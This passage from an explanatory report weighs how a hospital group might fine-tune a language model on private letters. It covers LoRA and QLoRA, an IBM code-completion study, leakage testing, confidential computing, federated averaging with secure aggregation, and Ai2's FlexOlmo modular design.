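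Internal data accounted for 2.8 of the 10.1 points gained on office requests. The rest came from public and artificial examples, which taught the model skills any company would want. Instruction and formatting errors had made up 37.9% of the failures T-Tech found in its traffic. The internal examples paired real staff requests with answers written by a larger Qwen model, so the tuned model learned what T-Tech's employees ask for but not how they would have answered. By contrast, a hospital that trains a model on codes its own coders chose would give it information that public data does not contain.

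### LoRA and QLoRA

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix. LoRA, the usual way of making an adapter, leaves the original matrix W alone and replaces it in the calculation with

W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so that their product has the same shape as W. (In practice a constant scales BA.) Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 × 16 numbers and A has 16 × 4,096, or 131,072 together. The training program adjusts only those, 0.78% of the original count. B starts as all zeros, so the model begins training exactly as it was.

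The restriction does little harm if the dataset is not too large. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Adapting only the attention matrices, as many developers had done, gave clearly worse results than adapting the model's other large matrices. Baseten (2025), which helps companies run models, got similar results on a clinical note-writing task. Ranks of 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. Those examples averaged about 6,000 tokens, or 180 million in total, close to the most that Dai and colleagues' 100,000 letters could contain. Rank 16 would therefore be a sensible starting point for the hospital group. That recommendation would not extend to an archive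 the size of Spirit Airlines', particularly for continued pretraining, where researchers agree that LoRA does worse.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, even when the tuned models score equally.

QLoRA, a variant from 2023, saves memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. QLoRA rounds it to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits, and stores a shared scale for each small block of weights. The software expands each block back to 16 bits when a calculation needs it, then discards the expanded copy. The adapter stays at full precision because rounding would erase its tiny adjustments.

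Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, has 183 GB of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The estimate below shows the effect on a current model. It assumes that each number being trained takes 16 bytes, which covers the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, and that the adapter is 0.78% of the model's size.

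| Method | Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion weights) | Amazon Ergo (1.1 trillion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 144 GB | 17,600 GB (97 chips) |
| LoRA, weights in 16 bits | 19 GB | 2,340 GB (13 chips) |
| QLoRA, weights in 4 bits | 6 GB | 690 GB (4 chips) |

Training also needs memory for intermediate results, so the real figures are higher. A server with eight B200s has 1,464 GB and could probably hold Ergo under QLoRA, but it could not hold Kimi K3, whose weights alone take 1,400 GB at 4 bits. The small model fits on a good desktop graphics card.

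### A test on two private codebases

In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, IBM researchers Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) compared tuning with retrieval on two private codebases: a database product with 13 million lines of C/C++ and a 1.3-million-line Java system for managing buildings and equipment. They wanted a model that completes code when a programmer presses a key, without a written prompt.

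Finkler and colleagues' software cut the code into natural units, such as the arguments of a function call or the body of a loop, and kept those between 50 and 1,000 bytes. It paired each unit with the code before it and added a marker showing where to stop. The database product's code yielded 200,000 pairs, which they used to tune two models with eight billion weights. For retrieval, they put the same pairs in a searchable store and added the three to five closest matches to the untuned model's prompt.

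The researchers took the test completions from whole files that they had kept out of training. When they had held out only parts of files, the scores were better than the programmers' experience justified, because parts of the same file resemble each other. The hospital group should likewise keep all of a test patient's letters out of training, since doctors paste text from one letter into the next.

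The table gives the number of single-character edits needed to turn the answer from IBM's Granite model into the correct code, so lower is better. The count excludes anything the model wrote after the best stopping point.

| Code to complete | C/C++: untuned | C/C++: retrieval | C/C++: tuned | Java: untuned | Java: retrieval | Java: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 84 | 82 | 42 | 40 | 37 | 21 |
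| Logging | 347 | 170 | 129 | 40 | 39 | 29 |
| Function bodies | 404 | 338 | 321 | 343 | 226 | 224 |
| Loop bodies | 284 | 301 | 238 | 142 | 146 | 153 |
| "If" branches | 188 | 194 | 229 | 132 | 226 | 144 |
| "Else" branches | 186 | 171 | 189 | 60 | 58 | 78 |

Tuning halved the edits for function calls, and retrieval barely changed them. Tuning also did best on logging, where the database team has its own elaborate conventions. It did worse than no customisation at all on "if" and "else" branches, whose contents depend mostly on what the programmer intends. (The Java retrieval figure for "if" branches repeats the one for function bodies and may be a copying error.)

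If the extra text after the answer is counted, the tuned model does far better in every case. On C/C++ logging, the distance is 9,783 for the untuned model, 10,188 with retrieval and 144 after tuning, because only the tuned model had learned to stop. These figures overstate the benefit of tuning, since an ordinary program could cut the answer off at the closing bracket.

The retrieval was also fairly basic. Finkler and colleagues did not test a 2026 coding agent, which would open the relevant files and look up how the team writes its log calls. Such an agent would take far longer than the tuned model, though. In their example, the tuned model answered in about a second, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models took 30 seconds or more, and the programmers gave poor ratings to waits of more than a couple of seconds. A small tuned model is probably still useful for this one task.

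### Testing for leakage and guarding the weights

Finkler and colleagues report no leakage test, which is understandable when the users are programmers who can already read the code. The hospital group would need to run the planted-code, membership and extraction tests on both the tuned and untuned models. It should decide before training which results would stop the release, because it is tempting to relax the criteria once the model exists.

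The finished adapter is easy to steal because it is small. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B would have about 44 million numbers, or under 90 MB at 16 bits each, which fits on a phone. The base model is public, so a thief needs to steal nothing else. The group should encrypt the file, log every copy, and delete superseded versions along with their backups. The rules on who may use a tuned model apply to the adapter as they do to a full set of weights.

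### Own servers, a private cloud account or a vendor's service

| | Own servers with no network link | Private cloud account | Vendor's tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | Any open-weight model that fits | Any open-weight model that fits | Those the vendor offers for tuning |
| Who could reach the letters | The group's own staff | Its staff and, in principle, the cloud company | Its staff and the vendor |
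| Where the tuned weights are | With the group | In the account, and the group can copy them out | Usually with the vendor |
| Who can retire the model | The group | The group | The vendor |

A server with no network link cannot send the letters out by accident. Staff have to check the model, the training software and every later update, then carry them in on disks. An insider could still copy the letters onto a disk and take them out.

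An organisation can use a private cloud account instead of buying hardware. Tuning a small adapter takes a machine hours or days, and the organisation can stop paying for the machine afterwards. It has to block outgoing connections, hold its own encryption keys and sign a data processing agreement with the cloud company.

A vendor's tuning service needs the least skill, but it may not last. OpenAI closed its self-serve service to new customers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has also turned away anyone who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and nobody can start a new tuning job after 6 January 2027. The hospital group has never tuned a model with OpenAI, so it can no longer use the service. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. OpenAI's explanation, according to Tessl, was that its newest models reduce the need for tuning. That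 may be true, but customers will still lose their approved and tested models on OpenAI's schedule. Such services also cover only some of a vendor's models, according to *DP-SelFT*.

### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data on a disk or network connection, but a processor has to decrypt data to calculate with it. Whoever controls the machine can then read it in memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to reduce this risk. The processor runs the customer's program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory it encrypts with keys that the machine's operator never has.

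The customer also needs to know that the sealed area is genuine. Suppose the hospital group rents such a machine:

1. The processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip.
2. The group's own key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the measurement with the software it expects.
3. Only then does it release the key that unlocks the letters, which stay encrypted until they are inside the sealed area.

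On Nvidia's recent chips, the protection extends to the graphics processors and the links between them, but it slows them somewhat. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that on eight B200s training was 10% to 13% slower, and answering requests was about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software. With badly configured software, the loss was 30% to 40%. In an academic test on the older H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% when answering requests. With well-configured software, the slowdown is small enough that speed is no longer much of a reason to refuse the protection.

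Security is the weaker side, and Asad and Grunseid did not test it. In 2025 researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device fitted between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that they work because current server chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values without the key. Using TEE.fail, researchers extracted the keys that sign the measurements, which would let an attacker pass the check in step 2 without a sealed area. Removing the root cause requires a hardware change, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

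Someone has to install the device by hand, so a guarded data centre resists these attacks better. But the guards work for the cloud company, which confidential computing is supposed to keep out. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone.

Sealed hardware also does not control what the program inside it does. A tuned model can still memorise a patient's diagnosis and repeat it to a user, even when the processor works as designed. Confidential computing is a good extra layer of protection in a cloud account with a company the group already has reason to trust, but it is a poor substitute for that trust.

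### Staff, hardware and ageing

Staff may well be the largest cost. The Oracle engineer who tuned a small model to write database queries spent four months on one adapter. T-Tech's paper has fourteen authors, though its model serves 116 million requests a month. Even IBM's researchers struggled with unstable training, and small changes to the settings or a new version of the base model sometimes made results much worse. A hospital that hires one person for this work also struggles to continue it when that person leaves.

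Hardware pays off when it is busy. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical mid-sized hospital that sends its own server 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or about 648,000 requests daily. A coding model alone would receive far fewer, and its server would be idle most of the time unless other applications shared it. At T-Tech, where applications share hardware, moving traffic to the company's tuned model cut the cost per token to between a quarter and a third of the larger Qwen model's, on 16 to 48 graphics processors.

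A tuned model also goes out of date. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) points out that tuning fixes a model's knowledge at the time of training, while a retrieval store can keep growing. The coding model will slowly become less accurate as new diagnosis codes appear and house rules change. The organisation also cannot reuse the adapter with a better base model, because B and A are corrections to one particular W. Each upgrade therefore requires training a new adapter, on the same letters if the retention rules still allow it, and then repeating the leakage tests.

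Owning the weights lets an organisation decide when to upgrade its model. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) reports that a tuned open-weight Qwen3-8B did somewhat worse than OpenAI's tuned GPT-4.1-mini, and that more training data narrowed the gap without closing it. The developers still deployed Qwen because of its cost and speed, and because no vendor could retire it.

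### When a stronger untuned model wins

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka measures the delay as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's delay was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January at four months.

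Those figures probably understate how far open models lag on internal work. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found them 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The larger gap is more relevant to a hospital's letters, which are also private. The hospital group would also be unlikely to run Kimi. If it tunes a model with nine billion weights, the relevant delay is the one for small models, which is much longer than three months.

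T-Tech's tuned 32B model beat an untuned model seven times as large on everyday office requests and about matched it on format rules. It did clearly worse on long conversations and on searching internal documents, and a few teams went back to larger models because they needed stronger agents. The same would probably be true in a hospital, where a strong untuned model should do better at answering an unusual question from twenty documents, or at any task with only a few dozen worked examples to tune on.

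*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested untuned open-weight models on preparing sensitive research data on local machines. The models reproduced the human-written scripts fairly well, and the study suggests that clearer descriptions of the data may now help more than further work on the model. The same descriptions can be reused when the model changes.

The hospital group should therefore compare its tuned model with the strongest untuned model its rules permit. The untuned model's prompt should include the coding manual and some well-chosen examples. The group can use a frontier model if its rules allow a vendor that retains no data, or the largest open-weight model its servers can run if no data may leave the building. It should repeat the comparison on its own letters each time a new model comes out, because untuned models will keep improving while its tuned model stays the same.

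## Fine-tuning across organisations without pooling data

A hospital with 100,000 coded letters can tune a model by itself, but one with 1,000 may have too few. Privacy law, duties of confidence or distrust can stop the smaller hospital from combining its letters with those of other hospitals. Federated fine-tuning lets several hospitals tune one model on all their letters while each keeps its letters on its own machines and shares only changes to the model's weights.

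Google researchers first developed federated learning for phones, to learn from what people type without collecting it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced the averaging procedure that most later work builds on.

### One round of federated averaging

Suppose three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 letters want to tune a shared adapter for the same open-weight model. They appoint a coordinator, perhaps a university. Each round of training then has five steps:

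1. The coordinator sends every hospital the current adapter.
2. Each hospital trains the adapter on its own letters, for example for one full pass.
3. Each hospital works out how much every number in the adapter has changed and sends these changes, Δ_k, to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more weight to hospitals with more letters.
5. It adds the average to the adapter and starts the next round.

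The average is

Δ = Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

where n_k is the number of letters at hospital k and n is the total. Here the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the hospitals changed one number in the adapter by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.2, then Δ = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.04. The number goes down although two of the three hospitals raised it, because the third has most of the letters.

If each hospital took a single training step on all its letters before reporting back, averaging their updates would give exactly the step that pooled training would take. But training this way needs very many rounds. McMahan and colleagues let each party take many steps per round, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The parties' models drift apart during a round, however, so the average only approximates pooled training.

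The organisations all have to start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a bad model if the two had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, the average did better than either model.

### Why adapters are harder to average

A LoRA adapter consists of two matrices, A and B, and the model uses only their product BA. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One hospital finishes a round with A = 1 and B = 2, so its product is 2. Another hospital with the same number of letters finishes with A = 3 and B = 0, so its product is 0. The average of the two products is 1, but if the coordinator averages the matrices separately, it gets A = 2 and B = 1, whose product is 2.

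The error arises because multiplying the separate averages also multiplies one hospital's B by the other's A. The product is (2×1 + 2×3 + 0×1 + 0×3) / 4, and the 2×3 combines two matrices that nobody trained together. *PreLort* (2026) calls such products cross-client terms. According to *CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the error grows when the parties' data differ more, and can grow when they take more steps between rounds.

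There are several ways to avoid it:

- **Freeze A.** If every hospital keeps the same A and trains only B, the separate average is exact, but the adapter can learn less.
- **Correct the base model.** The coordinator averages A and B separately, calculates the error (here 2 instead of 1) and adds the correction, −1, to the model's frozen weights.
- **Alternate.** The hospitals train only one of the matrices at a time. *FedFit* (2026) does this in some phases of training and corrects the error in the phases that train both.
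- **Split the adapter.** In Ma and colleagues' method, the coordinator decides at random, for each column of B and the matching row of A, which of the two all the hospitals will train in that round. A changed column never multiplies a changed row, so there is no error, and each hospital sends half as many numbers.

Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024), in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, measured how much the error matters. They divided a set of commonsense questions at random among three parties and tuned Llama 3.2 3B in a single round.

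| Method | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 86.4% |
| Separate averages, with the base model corrected | 86.0% |
| Separate averages | 83.6% |
| A frozen, only B trained | 77.4% |

Separate averaging lost under three points, and the correction recovered most of them. Freezing A gave far worse results than leaving the error uncorrected. The parties in this test had similar data, so the loss could be larger between real hospitals.

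### A benchmark with five simulated institutions

*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, May 2026) compares federated tuning with pooling all the data and with letting each institution tune alone. The benchmark uses four public datasets, two of medical exam questions and two of financial news or posts to be labelled positive, negative or neutral. The researchers divided each dataset among five simulated institutions on one machine and trained for four rounds.

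They tested LoRA, QLoRA and IA3. IA3 trains only a small set of factors that strengthen or weaken some of the model's internal signals. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | One institution alone | Federated | Pooled | Data sent per round | Memory per institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.51 GB | 28.7 GB |
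| QLoRA | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.51 GB | 20.7 GB |
| IA3 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.02 GB | 28.5 GB |

Federated tuning scored within two points of pooled tuning and far better than tuning by each organisation on its own data. QLoRA saved memory with almost no loss of accuracy, while IA3 sent very little data but scored lower. On one set of exam questions, the best medical model, II-Medical-8B, scored 0.66 when tuned on one organisation's data, 0.71 with federated tuning and 0.74 with pooled tuning.

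The researchers used one random seed, so small differences in these results mean little. On the other exam set, federated tuning of Llama 3 8B with LoRA scored higher than pooled tuning, 0.71 to 0.67. On the same set, federated tuning of FineMedLM-o1 scored 12 points below pooled tuning with LoRA but only 2 or 3 points below with QLoRA.

The researchers work for Sherpa.ai and ran everything on its federated learning platform, so the company has an interest in the result. The large advantage of federated tuning over each institution tuning on its own data is still believable, because each had on average only a fifth of the total. A hospital that already has plenty of letters would gain less.

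### When the hospitals' data differ

Hospitals treat different patients and write their letters differently. Within a round, each hospital's training fits the adapter more closely to its own letters, and the averaged adapter may not work well for any of them.

The benchmark tests this only lightly. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues made the institutions differ by varying how often each answer option was correct, so one might have more exam questions whose answer is B. All the questions still came from the same exams. Real hospitals differ in ways that matter more, such as abbreviations, specialties and internal rules.

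Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B to mark medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes from several sources, each standing in for a hospital. With two sites, the federated model had an F1 of 0.850 on intensive-care notes, against 0.856 for pooled training and 0.345 for the untuned model. Adding a third site lowered the federated score on the same notes by 0.047, to 0.803, and the pooled score by 0.016, to 0.840.

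Li and colleagues also tried weighting each site by its data as well as its size. With three sites, this did better than their simpler version on four of six tests, but not on the intensive-care notes.

The federated model did much better than models tuned at one site. In linking the marked items to each other, for example, it scored 0.860 on the intensive-care notes, while the single-site models averaged 0.648. But that average includes models tuned on one hospital's notes and tested on another's. A hospital deciding whether to join needs to know how the shared model compares with one tuned on the hospital's own letters, when both are tested on letters from that hospital.

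The results were more encouraging for a hospital that took no part in the training. On notes from Yale New Haven Health, the three-site federated model scored 0.730, compared with 0.397 for the untuned model and 0.733 for the pooled model. The test was small, with 291 sentences from four patients' records.

If one hospital codes a suspected diagnosis as confirmed and another codes only the symptoms, averaging cannot resolve the disagreement, and the shared adapter will learn some mixture of the two rules. Each hospital could then tune the shared adapter further on its own letters, or put its house rules in the model's context.

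### What the other participants can learn

The letters never leave the hospital, but the updates and the shared adapter do, and both depend on the letters. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a model that only counts words, where an update shows exactly which words a person typed. Updates to a large language model are harder to read. But a coordinator can add one hospital's update to the adapter it sent out to get that hospital's tuned adapter, then run any of the usual extraction and membership tests on it.

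The other participants are well placed to attack the shared adapter because they have the weights and know what such letters look like. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, simulated such an attack with five parties that held Chinese legal documents. One party followed the training rules but tried to recover personal details from another's files. It prompted the shared model with the words that came just before names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents, and collected what the model wrote next.

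With about 71,000 prompts, each tried 15 times, the attacker recovered 20% to 31% of the 8,870 details that only the victim had, depending on the model. With three million prompts, it recovered up to 56.6%.

The untuned models produced almost as many of the victim's details as the tuned ones. With the smaller set of prompts, the tuned version of Baichuan2-7B produced 2,568 details and the untuned version produced 2,566. With a far larger set, another model, Qwen, produced 5,165 after tuning and 4,919 before it. Most of the recovered details must therefore have been lucky guesses or text the models had already seen in pretraining, since the court documents are public. This also explains why replacing the personal details with asterisks before training barely reduced the count.

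Hu and colleagues reply that some details came only from the tuned models. But the tuned Baichuan2 produced 407 details that the untuned one missed, and the untuned one produced 405 that the tuned one missed, so chance could explain both. Hu and colleagues also attacked two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents and recovered 23% and 26% after one round of tuning. Without the same count for the untuned versions, those figures could include many guesses too.

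The study is weak evidence of leakage between parties, but it does not show that federated tuning is safe. A federated model is still a tuned model, so the three hospitals would need to run the usual leakage tests on the model with their shared adapter and compare the results with those for the untuned model.

### Secure aggregation and added noise

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the earlier example, the weighted changes were 0.05, 0.03 and −0.12. Suppose the secret numbers are 7 for hospitals 1 and 2, −4 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 11 for hospitals 2 and 3:

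- Hospital 1 sends 0.05 + 7 − 4 = 3.05.
- Hospital 2 sends 0.03 − 7 + 11 = 4.03.
- Hospital 3 sends −0.12 + 4 − 11 = −7.12.

The coordinator adds these up and gets −0.04, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel out. Protocols used in practice work with very large whole numbers, so that a masked update looks completely random, and can still finish the sum if a hospital drops out halfway.

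The protection is weak when there are few participants. If two of the three hospitals work together, they can subtract their own updates from the total to get the third hospital's. In a federation of two, each participant can always get the other's update this way.

Secure aggregation also rules out some ways of averaging adapters. To correct the base model, the coordinator needs each hospital's BA, and a masked BA is as large as the weight matrix, 128 times the size of the adapter in the earlier rank-16 example. Methods that freeze A or split the adapter need only sums of A and B, so they fit secure aggregation much better.

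It does not protect the shared adapter, which every participant receives. Differential privacy can help protect the adapter if every hospital applies it during training, and it protects the updates too. But each hospital can then hide a letter only among its own letters, so the noise would do the most damage at the hospital with 1,000 letters. The hospitals could each add part of the noise if they securely combined their gradients at every training step, but this would give up the saving in rounds.

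Li and colleagues added random noise to the adapters that the sites sent. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 hardly changed the scores, and 0.01 lowered them by about 5%. They chose the size of the noise directly instead of calculating it from a target ε. How well noise of a given size protects the letters depends on how much one letter can change the update.

| Risk | Keeping data local | Secure aggregation | Noise in each hospital's training |
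|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies every hospital's letters from one store | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| The coordinator studies one hospital's update | No protection | Prevents it if enough hospitals are honest | Limits what it learns about a letter |
| A participant attacks the shared adapter | No protection | No protection | Limits what it learns about a letter |
| A participant sends a false update | No protection | Makes it harder to notice | No protection |
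| Participants learn each other's methods | No protection | No protection | Little protection |

The last row matters most for companies. Rival factories should not tune a shared model on their failure records if they regard the patterns in those records as trade secrets.

### Law, cheating and ownership

Federated tuning still requires a legal basis. In the EU, each hospital needs the same justification for training on its patients' letters as it would for tuning a model on its own. Keeping the records in separate places would not have satisfied the doctors who objected to Foresight's purpose.

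The updates may also be personal data. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous can reasonably be applied to an update, since an update contains much the same information. The hospitals would be wise to treat their updates as personal data and sign a data processing agreement with the coordinator. An American hospital could treat its updates as patient information and require a business associate agreement. Erasure is also harder than in a single hospital, because completely removing one patient's letters from the adapter would require all three hospitals to train again from the round that first used them.

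Participants can cheat. In federated averaging, the coordinator relies on each hospital's own count of its letters. If the largest hospital claimed 60,000 letters instead of 6,000, its weight would rise from 60% to 94%. A participant could also skip the training, send random changes and still receive the finished adapter.

A participant's contribution is usually measured by training with and without it and comparing the results, which takes a lot of computing and requires a test set that everybody trusts. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agreement instead. For each number in the adapter, two participants report whether their training raised or lowered it. They gain a reward when their reports agree and lose one when their reports about unrelated numbers agree, so somebody who always reports "raised",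 or answers at random, earns nothing on average. The paper proves that honest work earns the most if fewer than half the participants cheat, under assumptions that include every honest participant doing better than chance.

Judging participants by how closely their model changes agree can fail when most of them cheat, which takes only two in a federation of three. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of value, since a children's hospital's changes might differ from the others' because its letters contain something theirs lack. Finally, the method requires someone to see the direction of each participant's changes, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

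The amount of data sent between sites is a smaller problem than it used to be. In Li and colleagues' two-site experiment, sending the whole of Llama 3.1 8B would have taken 239 GB, while sending only the adapter took 1.25 GB. The larger burden is that every hospital needs a machine that can train the model, the same software version, and staff to keep it running on a common schedule. This is hardest for small hospitals, which stand to gain the most.

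It is also unclear who owns the result of joint tuning. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ownership of the updated model among the reasons why tuning all the weights is impractical in a federation. When a developer doesn't want to hand over its model, some methods send the participants a compressed imitation, on which they train an adapter. For three hospitals using an open-weight model, the ownership questions concern the adapter. Each hospital ends up with a full copy of it, so the contract should specify who may sell or publish it and what a hospital that leaves must delete.

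### FlexOlmo and removable modules

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), avoids averaging altogether. Each owner trains a separate module on its own data, and anyone running the combined model can leave a module out. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how it works:

1. The developers train a model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text and give it to every data owner.
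2. Each owner copies the model's feedforward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, and trains the copy on its own data. The original stays frozen beside it, so the copy learns to work with it. The owner also trains a vector that represents the kind of text its module suits.
3. To build the combined model, someone places the modules side by side. At each layer, software compares the current token with the vectors and passes it to the best-matching modules, up to four in the final model.

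Each owner trains its module separately, so the owners don't need a common schedule. If one withdraws its module, nothing trained on its data remains in the combined model, because no other module was trained on that data. In federated averaging, each round combines all the parties' updates into the same weights, so a party cannot later remove its contribution. According to Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), owners can deactivate their data at any time, but this depends on who runs the model, since anyone who has already downloaded a module can keep using it.

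Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven simulated closed datasets, including news, code and academic papers. The average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one, compared with 47.6 for the best earlier method of merging separately trained models. In a smaller test with three closed datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data separate lowered performance, but not by a great deal. Removing the news module lowered the scores for writing news and barely affected unrelated tasks.

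The modules can leak training text. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and counted how many documents each model could reproduce almost exactly in ten attempts. A model that had never seen the documents reproduced 0.1%, an ordinary model tuned on them 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with the mathematics module 0.7%. The researchers recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data. At a rate of 0.7%, a model would reproduce 700 of 100,000 discharge letters, although medical text may be easier or harder to reproduce than mathematical text.

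The three hospitals have too little text to use FlexOlmo as Shi and colleagues did. In their experiment, each data owner trained on 50 billion tokens, over 200 times the maximum that Dai and colleagues' 100,000 letters could contain. An archive like Spirit Airlines' would be closer to the right size.

FlexMoRE makes the modules smaller by replacing most of the full-size ones with low-rank adapters. A team at the University of Southern Denmark and the firm Ordbogen developed it for the Danish Foundation Models project, as Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes. Its best version did better than a model with full-size modules while using less than a third of the weights. The project's stated aim is for hospitals, universities and public bodies to contribute data that they cannot share, but it does not yet have a working service.

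### Simulations and real use

Almost all the results for language models come from simulations. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues used parts of public datasets on one machine to represent institutions, Hu and colleagues also simulated the participating parties, and Ai2 assembled its closed datasets from text it already had. Li and colleagues used real clinical notes, but from existing datasets that stood in for the participating hospitals. None of these experiments had to deal with a hospital going offline or a lawyer refusing to let it share a model update.

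Organisations do use federated learning with much smaller models. Google trains the models that suggest the next word in its Gboard keyboard on users' phones. In MELLODDY, a European project that ended in 2022, ten drug companies jointly trained models to predict the properties of molecules without showing each other their data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, twenty hospitals around the world trained a model to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. These projects show that competitors and hospitals in different countries can agree on contracts and keep the computer systems running. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which can store and repeat whole passages of their training text.

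Before setting up a federation, the three hospitals could try the simpler option of sharing one adapter. Dai and colleagues' coding model carried over to a second hospital, so an adapter tuned at one hospital may work at the others. The hospital with 6,000 letters could tune the adapter by itself, test it for leaks and lend it to the other two, which would score it on their own letters. If it does nearly as well there as at the first hospital, the three can avoid the work of running a federation.
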